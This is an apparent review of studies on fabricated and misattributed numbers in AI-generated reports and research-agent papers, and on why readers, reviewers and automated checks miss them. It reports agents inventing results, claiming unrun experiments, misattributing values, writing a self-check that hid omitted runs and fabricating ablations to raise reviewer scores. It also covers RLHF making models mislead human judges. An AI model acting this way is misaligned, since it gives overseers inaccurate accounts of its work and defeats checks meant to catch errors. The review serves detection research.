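The research agents made similar mistakes. In one example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent assumed that a bank's revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its own table had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years. That works out as follows:

(250 / 128.7)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 9.9%

The researchers found hardly any such contradictions in the professional reports. They suspect that the agents work on the sections of a report in parallel without reconciling the results.

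This kind of review can miss an error that fits its context, because it tests only whether a figure is believable. In the auditors' risk formula, such an error raises AP, the chance that analytical procedures miss it, but not TD, the chance that a comparison with invoices or other records misses it. Suppose 10% of figures are wrong before any checking, AP is 50% and TD is 10%. Then 0.5% of figures are wrong and undetected. If every error fits the trend so well that AP rises to 100%, the undetected share doubles to 1%. For a reader who checks only whether figures are plausible, that share rises from 5% to 10%.

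### Why realistic numbers can pass a digit test

Auditors also have a statistical test for invented figures. In many large collections of financial amounts, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

By this formula, 30.1% of amounts begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Growth helps explain the pattern. A company whose revenue grows by 10% a year spends more than seven years between $1 billion and $2 billion, when the first digit is 1, but only about one year between $9 billion and $10 billion, when it is 9. Auditors use the law on the theory that people who make up figures spread the first digits too evenly.

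The test, which Li and Liu did not apply, would probably have exposed their models' fabrications. Of the eight dollar amounts on their list of recurring figures, seven begin with 1. When each amount is weighted by the number of summaries it appeared in, those beginning with 1 make up two-thirds of the language-trained model's total and nearly all of the arithmetic-trained model's. These shares exclude the other amounts the models wrote, which are not on the list.

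A model that has learned the real distribution of amounts would not produce such an excess. If about 30% of the amounts it invents begin with 1, they pass a first-digit test, for the same reason that no reader can tell true claims from false ones when both follow the same distribution.

Misattributed figures pass a first-digit test even more easily. Shuffling the revenues in a table of 1,000 companies can give nearly every company the wrong figure, but it leaves the frequency of each first digit unchanged. Small errors can also escape the test, since $4.31 billion and the true $4.17 billion both begin with 4.

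The test also needs far more numbers than most reports contain. The research agents' reports each had roughly 16 to 27 numerical claims. Among 20 amounts that follow Benford's law, about six should begin with 1, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. Many of the numbers in such a report are growth rates, margins or share prices, which often lie in too narrow a range for the law to apply. For example, genuine growth rates between 4% and 9% never begin with 1.

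### Invented sources in consultancies' reports

Several large consultancies have published reports with invented sources, despite having reviewers and a reputation to protect. These cases offer some evidence of how people discover such errors outside experiments.

Fortune (2025) reports that a researcher named Rudge was reading a Deloitte report for the Australian government when he came across a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Sydney University. The title was outside her field, constitutional law, and he had never heard of the book, so he immediately suspected that an AI had made it up. He might have missed a fabricated title within her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version and, according to Ghani, refunded part of its fee.

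*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Deloitte's Canadian firm attached real researchers' names to several fake studies in a report on the shortage of nurses and doctors.

The organisations that a report describes can also recognise false claims, because they know things about their own affairs that ordinary readers don't. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them.

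GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the 45 citations in the same KPMG report. GPTZero sells software that checks citations, so it has an interest in finding errors, but it published its verdict on every reference. It judged five citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to a recognisable source but had a paraphrased title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 traceable sources, GPTZero found that 12 supported the claim they were cited for, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it.

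Most of the failed citations had a plausible subject but pointed to the wrong source. The report credited the railway company JR East with using AI agents to predict disruptions, but the closest source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. For the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the source mentioned "agents", but they were human employees. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents, and that the tool added agents to examples that didn't have them. That would explain why the errors suited the report so well.

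GPTZero's software has since found more cases. International Accounting Bulletin reports that GPTZero's earlier investigations prompted EY and KPMG to withdraw their reports, and that the Financial Times verified its findings of fabricated citations and misattributed material in reports by PwC. *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that PwC published them to win consulting work in the Middle East. Most recently, Accenture was accused of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

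These cases are weak evidence of which errors are most common, because they include only errors that someone caught. Citation software finds references that match no known source, so reports with phantom or garbled citations attract attention that a report with perfect references and wrong numbers would not.

The KPMG report may contain one such number. It states that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, citing "KPMG research". KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gives 71%, and the previous year's gave 64%. GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation, such as the figure coming from a different survey. The 55% figure sounds as plausible as 71%, and news coverage of the report repeated it.

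## When an AI research agent reports a wrong number, where does the number come from?

An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and turns them into a scientific paper. Few models are better grounded, because the agent produced the data itself and can reopen the files while it writes. An investigator can also use those files to trace a wrong number to its source.

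*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, the agent received a scientist's paper, the code and data behind it, and a follow-up idea from one of the paper's authors. It was told to write a new paper in which every number could be traced to an entry in its logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then compared the 135 resulting papers with the agents' files. Only 21 passed this integrity audit, and GPT-6 Astra had written 11 of them.

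Missing one criterion was enough to fail a paper, but most failing papers missed more than one. The six agents that never passed met 54–67% of the criteria on average. The pass rate also depended on which model graded the papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the papers, and Claude passed 12, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

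Lee and colleagues sorted the 114 failures into overlapping groups. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The agents' own checks missed some of these errors. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion check based on the same schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

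### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025), reported that a coding agent produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The figure comes from ten machine-learning tasks run by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. In eight of them, the results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. Often the code had crashed and the agent had made up numbers to replace the missing results, despite instructions not to.

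Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether the newer agents had also invented their numbers. They first re-analysed all 540 judgments from *Into the Unknown*, four for each paper. Papers failed 52% of checks that the text matched the code and 38% of checks that numbers traced to a source, but only 1% of checks for results typed directly into the code. Typically, a paper described the agent's work slightly inaccurately, such as by reporting ten repeat runs when there had been nine.

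They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Setting aside 45 that were not results, 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and the annotators found no source for the other six. The sample contained too many numbers that software had already verified. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the misattributed share of unsupported numbers at 81%. Four of their examples show how varied these errors are:

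| What the paper reported | Where the value appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The run of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two members of the research team independently labeled 48 of the numbers as traceable or not, and they agreed on 47.

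### Why a presence check misses these errors

Suppose an agent tests a new method of forecasting temperature and saves these invented results:

| Method | City | Mean error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Oslo | 2.12 |
| New | Oslo | 2.47 |
| New | Rome | 1.63 |

Its paper then gives the new method's mean error in Oslo as 1.63°C, which would be a clear improvement on the old method's 2.12. A presence check searches the file for 1.63 and finds it, so the claim passes. A provenance check looks up the new method's error in Oslo and finds 2.47, which is worse than the old method's. If the agent had written 1.71, which isn't in the file, both checks would have caught the error. Citations to a real but wrong source pass existence checks in the same way.

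In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a presence check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. One reason is that an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them. To measure this, they took numbers from the papers and added seven units in the last decimal place, which would turn 0.4583 into 0.4590. Of these deliberately wrong values, 88% matched something in the files.

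This also weakens the 81% figure. The annotators labelled a number as misattributed if its value occurred only for some other quantity, whether or not the agent had copied it from there, so a plausible made-up number would often get that label by coincidence. The 1.57 seconds in the table is probably an example. The 0.9992 is more convincing as a case of copying, because it is the same measurement for a competing method. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe matches with unrelated lines as only a few cases, but they don't give a count for each kind of error, so the true share of misattributions could be well below 81%.

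The six numbers without a source may not be fabrications either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved the results.

Rerunning the code does not settle where a number came from. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that an experiment can reproduce the reported number even when its code departs from the paper's method. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published findings, therefore credits a matching value only if a grader can trace it to an actual run.

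### How the provenance checker works

An agent's files may contain thousands of entries with labels such as "rel_l2_std", so it is hard to tell which one a sentence refers to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that first finds the entries whose values match the number in the claim, then checks whether their labels fit the claim.

The program first collects every entry that rounds to the reported number. It searches only result files and logs, because a number in the agent's own prose or code is no evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips large blocks of raw data, which rarely contain the summary figures that papers report.

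It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching entry:

score = shared words / √(all distinct words × words in the claim)

The program certifies a claim only if its best match scores at least 0.12. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring entry was a configuration setting, at 0.11, so the program did not certify the claim.

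Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, numbers slightly above or below the reported one. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If the search for any decoy turns up an entry that fits the sentence as well as the reported number's best match does, that match could be luck, so the program doesn't certify the number. This step cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

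Of the 85 numbers that the program certified in the labelled sample, 78 (92%) were traceable. The rules were fixed before labelling began, and on papers held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. However, the program certifies only about 23% of all numerical results, and certification does not show whether the experiment was sound.

The more closely a wrong number's source resembles the right one, the more easily the number passes the scoring. This weakness matters for context-calibrated confabulation. In the forecasting example, the claim's words are "new", "Oslo", "mean" and "error", and the labels on 1.63 are "new", "Rome", "mean" and "error". They share three of five distinct words, so the score is 3 / √(5 × 4), or about 0.67. No decoy between 1.53 and 1.73 matches anything in the file. The program would certify the error, because it never compares the Rome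 entry with the Oslo entry, which fits the claim better.

### A stricter checker or a better one?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage in the paper and the three best-matching entries, which was the evidence the annotators had started from. The model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so a strong model missed 40% of the misattributions even when it had the relevant entries.

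Claude was better than the program at telling good numbers from bad ones. If declining to accept a number counts as flagging it, the program flagged 87% of the errors but also 51% of the traceable numbers, while Claude flagged 64% of the errors and only 5% of the traceable numbers. By the signal-detection formula, Claude's sensitivity is about 2.0 and the program's is about 1.1. The program let fewer errors through mainly because it accepted so few numbers.

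Claude and the program work well together. Among the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. However, Claude's performance depended on the program, which had picked out the three entries from the agent's files.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The program did not certify 126 of the results in the labelled sample, but the annotators traced 80 of those to the right source. Treating every uncertified number as an error would therefore usually have been a mistake. After adjustment for the sampling, 57% of the uncertified numbers in the final test and 72% of those in the earlier sample were traceable.

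Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify. For 13, the program had found the right entry but scored the match slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and its other words lowered the score. Six came from dense tables where neighbouring values fitted equally well. For the other 18, an entry with a vague label or a line from a log had scored higher than the correct entry.

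Shen and colleagues faced a similar problem with 188 sets of code and reports by research agents. They set aside 92 as unverifiable, mostly because the data or trained models were no longer available, and did not count them as inconsistent.

The distinction also affects comparisons between agents. Across 99 papers, the program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and only 8–17% of those from each of the other seven agents. Some of this gap may come from how clearly each agent labelled its files rather than how traceable its numbers were. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the difference in traceability is real, because the program recognised about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. That argument is weak because they drew about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which pushes those recognition rates towards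 each other.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case because GPT-6 Astra, as judge, rated its papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The format of its result files does not explain the low rate, since 99% of the numbers appeared somewhere in them. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each paper, so it looked mainly at headline figures. Opus 5.5 may have reported those correctly and other numbers less reliably, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because confirming it would take a labelled sample of the agent's numbers.

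### Errors away from the main result

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built an agent that extends an existing paper, then compared its drafts with its code and results. In the three papers they examined most closely, they found no citations to nonexistent works, but they did find several descriptions of secondary experiments that the agent had never run. These appeared in supplementary analysis and in ablation studies, which remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it matters. The researchers warn that human reviewers could easily miss such errors in these sections.

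Feedback made the problem worse. When an AI reviewer criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies, the agent often made some up, and the draft's review score rose. The reviewer had only the text, so it could not detect that the experiments did not exist. In one of the three projects, drafts that scored higher than the one the authors selected contained more hallucinated numbers and claims.

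The agent still invented data after being told not to. It fabricated less once the developers also gave it detailed, structured summaries of the real experiments, and it made far fewer copying errors once software converted the ablation results into finished tables. In both cases the agent had produced real results, and the change made them easier for it to find and use. This suggests that good access to real data lowers the error rate, although Miyai and colleagues give no before-and-after counts.

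### Would the errors look different without the files?

Every agent in *Into the Unknown* had access to its own data, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study cannot show what effect grounding had. Part of the pattern would appear simply because the agents had files. An agent with no result files cannot copy a number from the wrong one, and the more files an agent has, the more often a number it invents will match one in them by chance. The share of wrong numbers classed as misattributions would therefore rise with the volume of data even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

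Comparing the study with *MLR-Bench* suggests a shift from invented results to misplaced ones, but the agents were more than a year apart and worked on different problems. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) offers a closer comparison on *MLR-Bench*'s ten tasks. Its system keeps a lasting record of its hypotheses, failures and evidence, and its papers relied on real data more often than those of two other systems running on the same models. However, the system also scans its results for fake data and sends suspect runs back for repair, so the record may not explain all of the improvement. Woo and colleagues did not test whether readers found the remaining errors harder to notice.

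Alfaqeeh and colleagues also did not test whether readers would notice the wrong numbers. Their annotators were looking for the source of each number and had the files to search, which is very different from reading a finished paper. The best hint about readers comes from *MLR-Bench*, where human reviewers worked mainly from the text. They caught some fabrications because the values made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing that should have been close to 0.5. A fidelity of 0.9992 taken from the baseline run gives a reader no such clue, because a real experiment of the same kind produced it. The automated judge in *MLR-Bench*, which could also inspect the code and logs, found more of the fabricated results than the reviewers.

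Most readers could not make that comparison. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

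## How well do readers notice errors that fit what they expect?

A reader who has only the finished text must check each claim against what they already know. Psychologists have studied failures of this check since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments on this "Moses illusion". Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. When the questions became statements to mark true or false, people overlooked 26.5% of the errors. A third experiment replaced Noah with other names. People missed the error more often when the name was more closely related to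 Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon.

Carelessness explains little of why people miss these errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 20 sound and 20 faulty questions, each with "can't say" as an option. The students answered 49% of the faulty questions as if they were sound and chose "can't say" for only 39%. In later experiments, letting participants win or lose money on their answers weakened the illusion only slightly.

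Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested whether a closer substitute is harder to catch. They gave 200 people trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong word. One group saw wrong words close to the right ones, such as Moses for Noah or Snow White for Cinderella. The other saw more distant ones, such as Goliath and Pocahontas. With unlimited time, people caught 30.1% of the close substitutes and 47.2% of the distant ones. With five seconds to answer and a pattern to memorise, they caught 13.5% and 28.9%. Both groups did about equally well on the questions without errors, so the second group wasn't just more inclined to reject any question.

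These figures give a rough idea of how much plausibility might reduce detection. Suppose a model's errors change from the Goliath kind to the Moses kind, so that readers catch 30.1% of them instead of 47.2%. The model would then have to make about 24% fewer errors, by the break-even formula, to keep the number of undetected errors the same. Supplying a CV reduced errors by far more than that in Feldman and colleagues' study. But the participants here were answering trivia questions, so their detection rates may not carry over to people proofreading a report.

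People who missed an error still had some doubt about their answers. In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, they were 72% confident on average in their wrong answers to faulty questions, compared with 90% in their right answers to sound ones. In the experiment with close and distant substitutes, people missed the close ones more often, but their confidence after a miss was about the same for both kinds (74% and 73%).

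### Why Moses passes and Nixon doesn't

The leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if the two overlap enough, without checking every word. *The Moses illusion* points out that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament characters to whom God gave commands related to water. Nixon has too little in common with Noah for the substitution to go unnoticed.

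*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews evidence against three other explanations. If people noticed the error and politely ignored it, they should find it easier to spot faulty questions than to answer them as intended, but they find it harder. If they skipped over the wrong word, they should spend less time on it when they miss the error, but if anything they spend more. If they couldn't recall the fact, studying it beforehand should help them catch the error. Studying made people faster and more knowledgeable, but they caught no more errors.

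Drawing attention to the crucial word may not help much either. Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study the correct facts, sometimes with the crucial word ("NOAH") in capitals and sometimes with another word ("TWO"). The students later caught 75% of the errors when the crucial word had been capitalized and 63% when the other word had. But they also wrongly rejected slightly more sound questions when the crucial word had been capitalized, and their measured ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones showed no significant difference. Kamas and colleagues conclude that emphasizing the crucial word made the students more suspicious but not more discerning. With so few students, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

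Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, also found that people were better at catching errors when there were more of them. Readers could therefore catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes when it makes fewer of them, even if those mistakes are no more convincing.

Partial matching suggests that readers may miss misattributed numbers. When a research agent reports the baseline method's fidelity as its own method's, only one feature is wrong, as with Moses. But the Moses illusion concerns facts that people already know, and almost nobody reading the paper knows the correct fidelity. The illusion can explain why readers miss errors they knew enough to catch. When they have never seen the correct number, the overlap between true and false values limits how well they can detect an error, however carefully they read.

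### Easy reading and repetition

A statement can also seem truer because it is easy to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged statements that a particular city was in a particular country. They more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out clearly against the background. *Processing of veracity cues* adds that people judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

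Models write true and false statements in equally smooth prose. If smooth prose affects readers as clear colours did, which the experiment didn't test, readers will accept more of both. In signal-detection terms, their criterion would shift while their sensitivity would stay the same. Making text harder to read has the opposite effect. According to *The Moses illusion*, people caught more errors when the font was hard to read, but did worse on questions that had no errors.

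Repetition has a larger effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the apparent non-publication of small studies with weak results. Repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

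Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that knowing the truth does not fully protect people from believing a falsehood they have read before. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it later, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked.

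Repeating a false claim can make it more believable, as when a report states an invented figure in its summary and again in its conclusion. But having read hundreds of true figures about a company doesn't mean a financial analyst will find a false one more believable. Ye and colleagues cite work suggesting that the repeated statement must keep its meaning, and that a new claim doesn't become more believable by mentioning the same things in a contradictory way. They suggest asking readers to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it, because the effect of repetition depends strongly on what people do at that point.

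### Small and large errors in model-written answers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how readers judge false answers from language models. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write three kinds of answer to each of 54 general questions: genuine, with a minor hallucination, and with a major hallucination. For example, the genuine answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it passes through the digestive system. The minor hallucination added that gum can often block the intestines. The major one claimed that gum wraps itself around the internal organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

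Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a third ran a search themselves. The table gives the average ratings:

| Evidence | Genuine answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
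| Supplied search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated answers with minor hallucinations only 0.32 points below genuine answers, and those with major hallucinations 0.97 points below. Errors closer to the truth lowered the rating less, as context-calibrated confabulation predicts. But part of that difference is reasonable, because an answer with one false sentence about gum is still mostly accurate, and a reader who spotted the error could fairly give it a 3 or a 4. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask participants to point out the false part, so we can't tell from the ratings how many people found it.

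The effect of the search results is clearer, because the comparison is between ratings of the same answers. Giving participants search results nearly doubled the gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 to 0.62 points. Ratings of genuine answers hardly changed, so the results made readers more discerning, not just more suspicious. When participants searched for themselves, the gap grew to 0.74, partly because they trusted the genuine answers more.

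Even so, the minor hallucinations scored above the midpoint of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer to the question, but a page that correctly explains what happens to swallowed gum may not mention blockages, and so may not contradict a false detail about them.

Readers did seem to sense a problem. When they had no search results, their confidence in their own ratings averaged 3.53 out of 5 for minor hallucinations, 3.74 for major ones and 3.91 for genuine answers. This lower confidence resembles the doubt that Beucler and colleagues measured in people who missed an error.

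The three models, all now old, wrote these falsehoods on request. Nahar and colleagues also didn't vary the information available to the models, so the experiment compares errors of different sizes, but not grounded answers with ungrounded ones.

Users' accounts suggest they rely on cues that plausible errors lack. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. A false answer that reads well lacks that sign, and people can't report errors they never noticed. One participant had not seen any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected by them.

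### Citations that readers don't open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations mainly made readers more trusting, though they might be expected to make readers more discerning if other supplied evidence does. The researchers had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links chosen at random from those for other people's questions.

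Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. Their detailed results support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. They don't report a direct test of that gain. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

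Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Checking meant hovering over a link to see its address, not reading the page, and people did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Checking may have lowered trust by exposing bad sources, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation. Seeing the address of a random citation didn't significantly lower people's trust in later answers.

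The results of both experiments can be true because the readers saw different things. Nahar and colleagues put the search results next to the answer or required participants to search, so the evidence was hard to avoid. Ding and colleagues showed a number in brackets, which readers could take as a sign of support without looking at the source.

The two studies also searched for sources differently. Nahar and colleagues searched for the question, which can turn up pages that contradict a false answer. Ding and colleagues searched for the text of the chatbot's answer, which is more likely to turn up pages that resemble that answer. A system that writes an answer first and then looks for sources to attach could have the same problem.

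Nahar and colleagues knew which answers were false, so they could measure whether readers told them apart from true ones. Ding and colleagues didn't check the chatbot's answers, many of which were probably right, so the extra trust may often have been deserved. Their experiment shows that citations can make readers less wary, but not that citations made them miss more errors.

In everyday work, people probably don't usually open citations. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy.

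### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models on human judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the judges miss some errors, the method also rewards wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing, but the model got no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. In the formula for undetected errors, r stayed about the same while 1 − d went up.

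The experiment shows that errors can become harder to catch without becoming rarer, but the cause was training for approval, not access to real data. Commercial models are trained both on real data and for approval, so comparing an old model with a new one can't separate the two effects. The judges also had a time limit, and might have caught more errors if they'd had longer.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages flattery in models. It also reviews findings that help from a model generally improves people's fact-checking but makes it worse when the model is convincingly wrong.

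Müller and colleagues have since developed a questionnaire that measures how reliable a model seems to its users. In a trial, 193 people rated answers to prompts meant to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave factual accuracy 0.34, the ability to verify sources 0.18, and freedom from deceptive presentation 0.09. The trial did not establish which answers were true, so the higher score for accuracy could mean that factual errors were less common than the other faults or that they were harder to notice.

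### When expertise helps

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested how much readers' knowledge helps them notice errors. They gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, some with false premises. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, though they were looking for gold.

The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. Each student answered questions from both fields, so differences in how careful the students were can't explain the advantage. But they still missed some errors in their own field, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the errors. They had the knowledge to catch these errors and were looking at the wrong word, but they didn't always check the word against what they knew.

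In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoyed analytical thinking rated major hallucinations lower than other participants did, but they were no better at spotting minor ones. They were still more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer.

Expertise helps most when an error conflicts with something the expert knows well, as the invented book in Deloitte's Australian report did. A doctor will immediately reject an absurd treatment, but clinicians have done little better than chance at spotting single-word medical errors.

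Experts did better than novices on familiar-looking errors in Cantor and Marsh's study, and none of the other evidence here shows them doing worse. A more cautious prediction is that their advantage shrinks as errors get closer to the truth. Testing this would require giving experts and novices the same set of errors, some close to the truth and some far from it.

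## How often do reviewers and editors catch fabrications in scientific papers?

Peer reviewers know their field and read manuscripts to criticise them, but they were missing most errors long before language models existed. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. A group that thought the paper was an ordinary assignment did no better or worse than the others, so the low scores probably weren't caused by reviewers knowing they were in an experiment.

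A larger trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, each with nine major errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training some of them after the first paper helped very little. A Cochrane review of ten studies also concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

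These trials tested flaws in method rather than fabrications. A reviewer who knows good practice can spot a biased way of assigning patients to treatments by reading the manuscript, but an invented reference or result may read exactly like a real one. Reviewers might catch more or fewer than 30% of invented references, depending mainly on whether they look them up.

### Contradictions within a paper

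Readers can detect some errors without an outside source. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published heart study, which contained 39. For example, the study reported that 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group. Participants missed 95.3% of the contradictions, and 62% of participants found none. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative scores.

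Half of the participants were medical students, but experience didn't help much. Those who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task still found only 11.5%.

Plausibility may still have contributed to these misses, since "18.1%" looks like any other percentage until somebody does the arithmetic. Participants were told to look for contradictions, but when the researchers asked afterwards, only 30% described searching for them in both of the main tables. Many had been reading for the study's conclusions, as they normally would.

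People who know what they are looking for seem to do much better. In Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each searched 100 trial reports for contradictions, spending a median of 23 minutes per report. The team agreed on 479 contradictions. The published counts imply that each scientist found about 46% of them on average, compared with 4.7% for the readers of the heart study, who spent a median of 20 minutes. The true gap may be smaller, because the papers were different and the 46% leaves out any contradictions that the whole team missed. Even among these practised readers, 62% of the contradictions were spotted by only one of the three.

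### Counting phantom citations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints (posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent articles from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journals.

Software searched for each title in a large index of academic works, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to things that weren't academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

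An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. It may be a real work that no database lists, or one whose title the software garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to decide which individual references were fake. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took the earlier share as the normal rate of ordinary failures and counted only the excess:

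phantom citations ≈ references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

If 0.5% of references had no match before language models and 0.9% have none now, about 400 of every 100,000 references are phantom citations, but nobody knows which of the 900 unmatched references they are.

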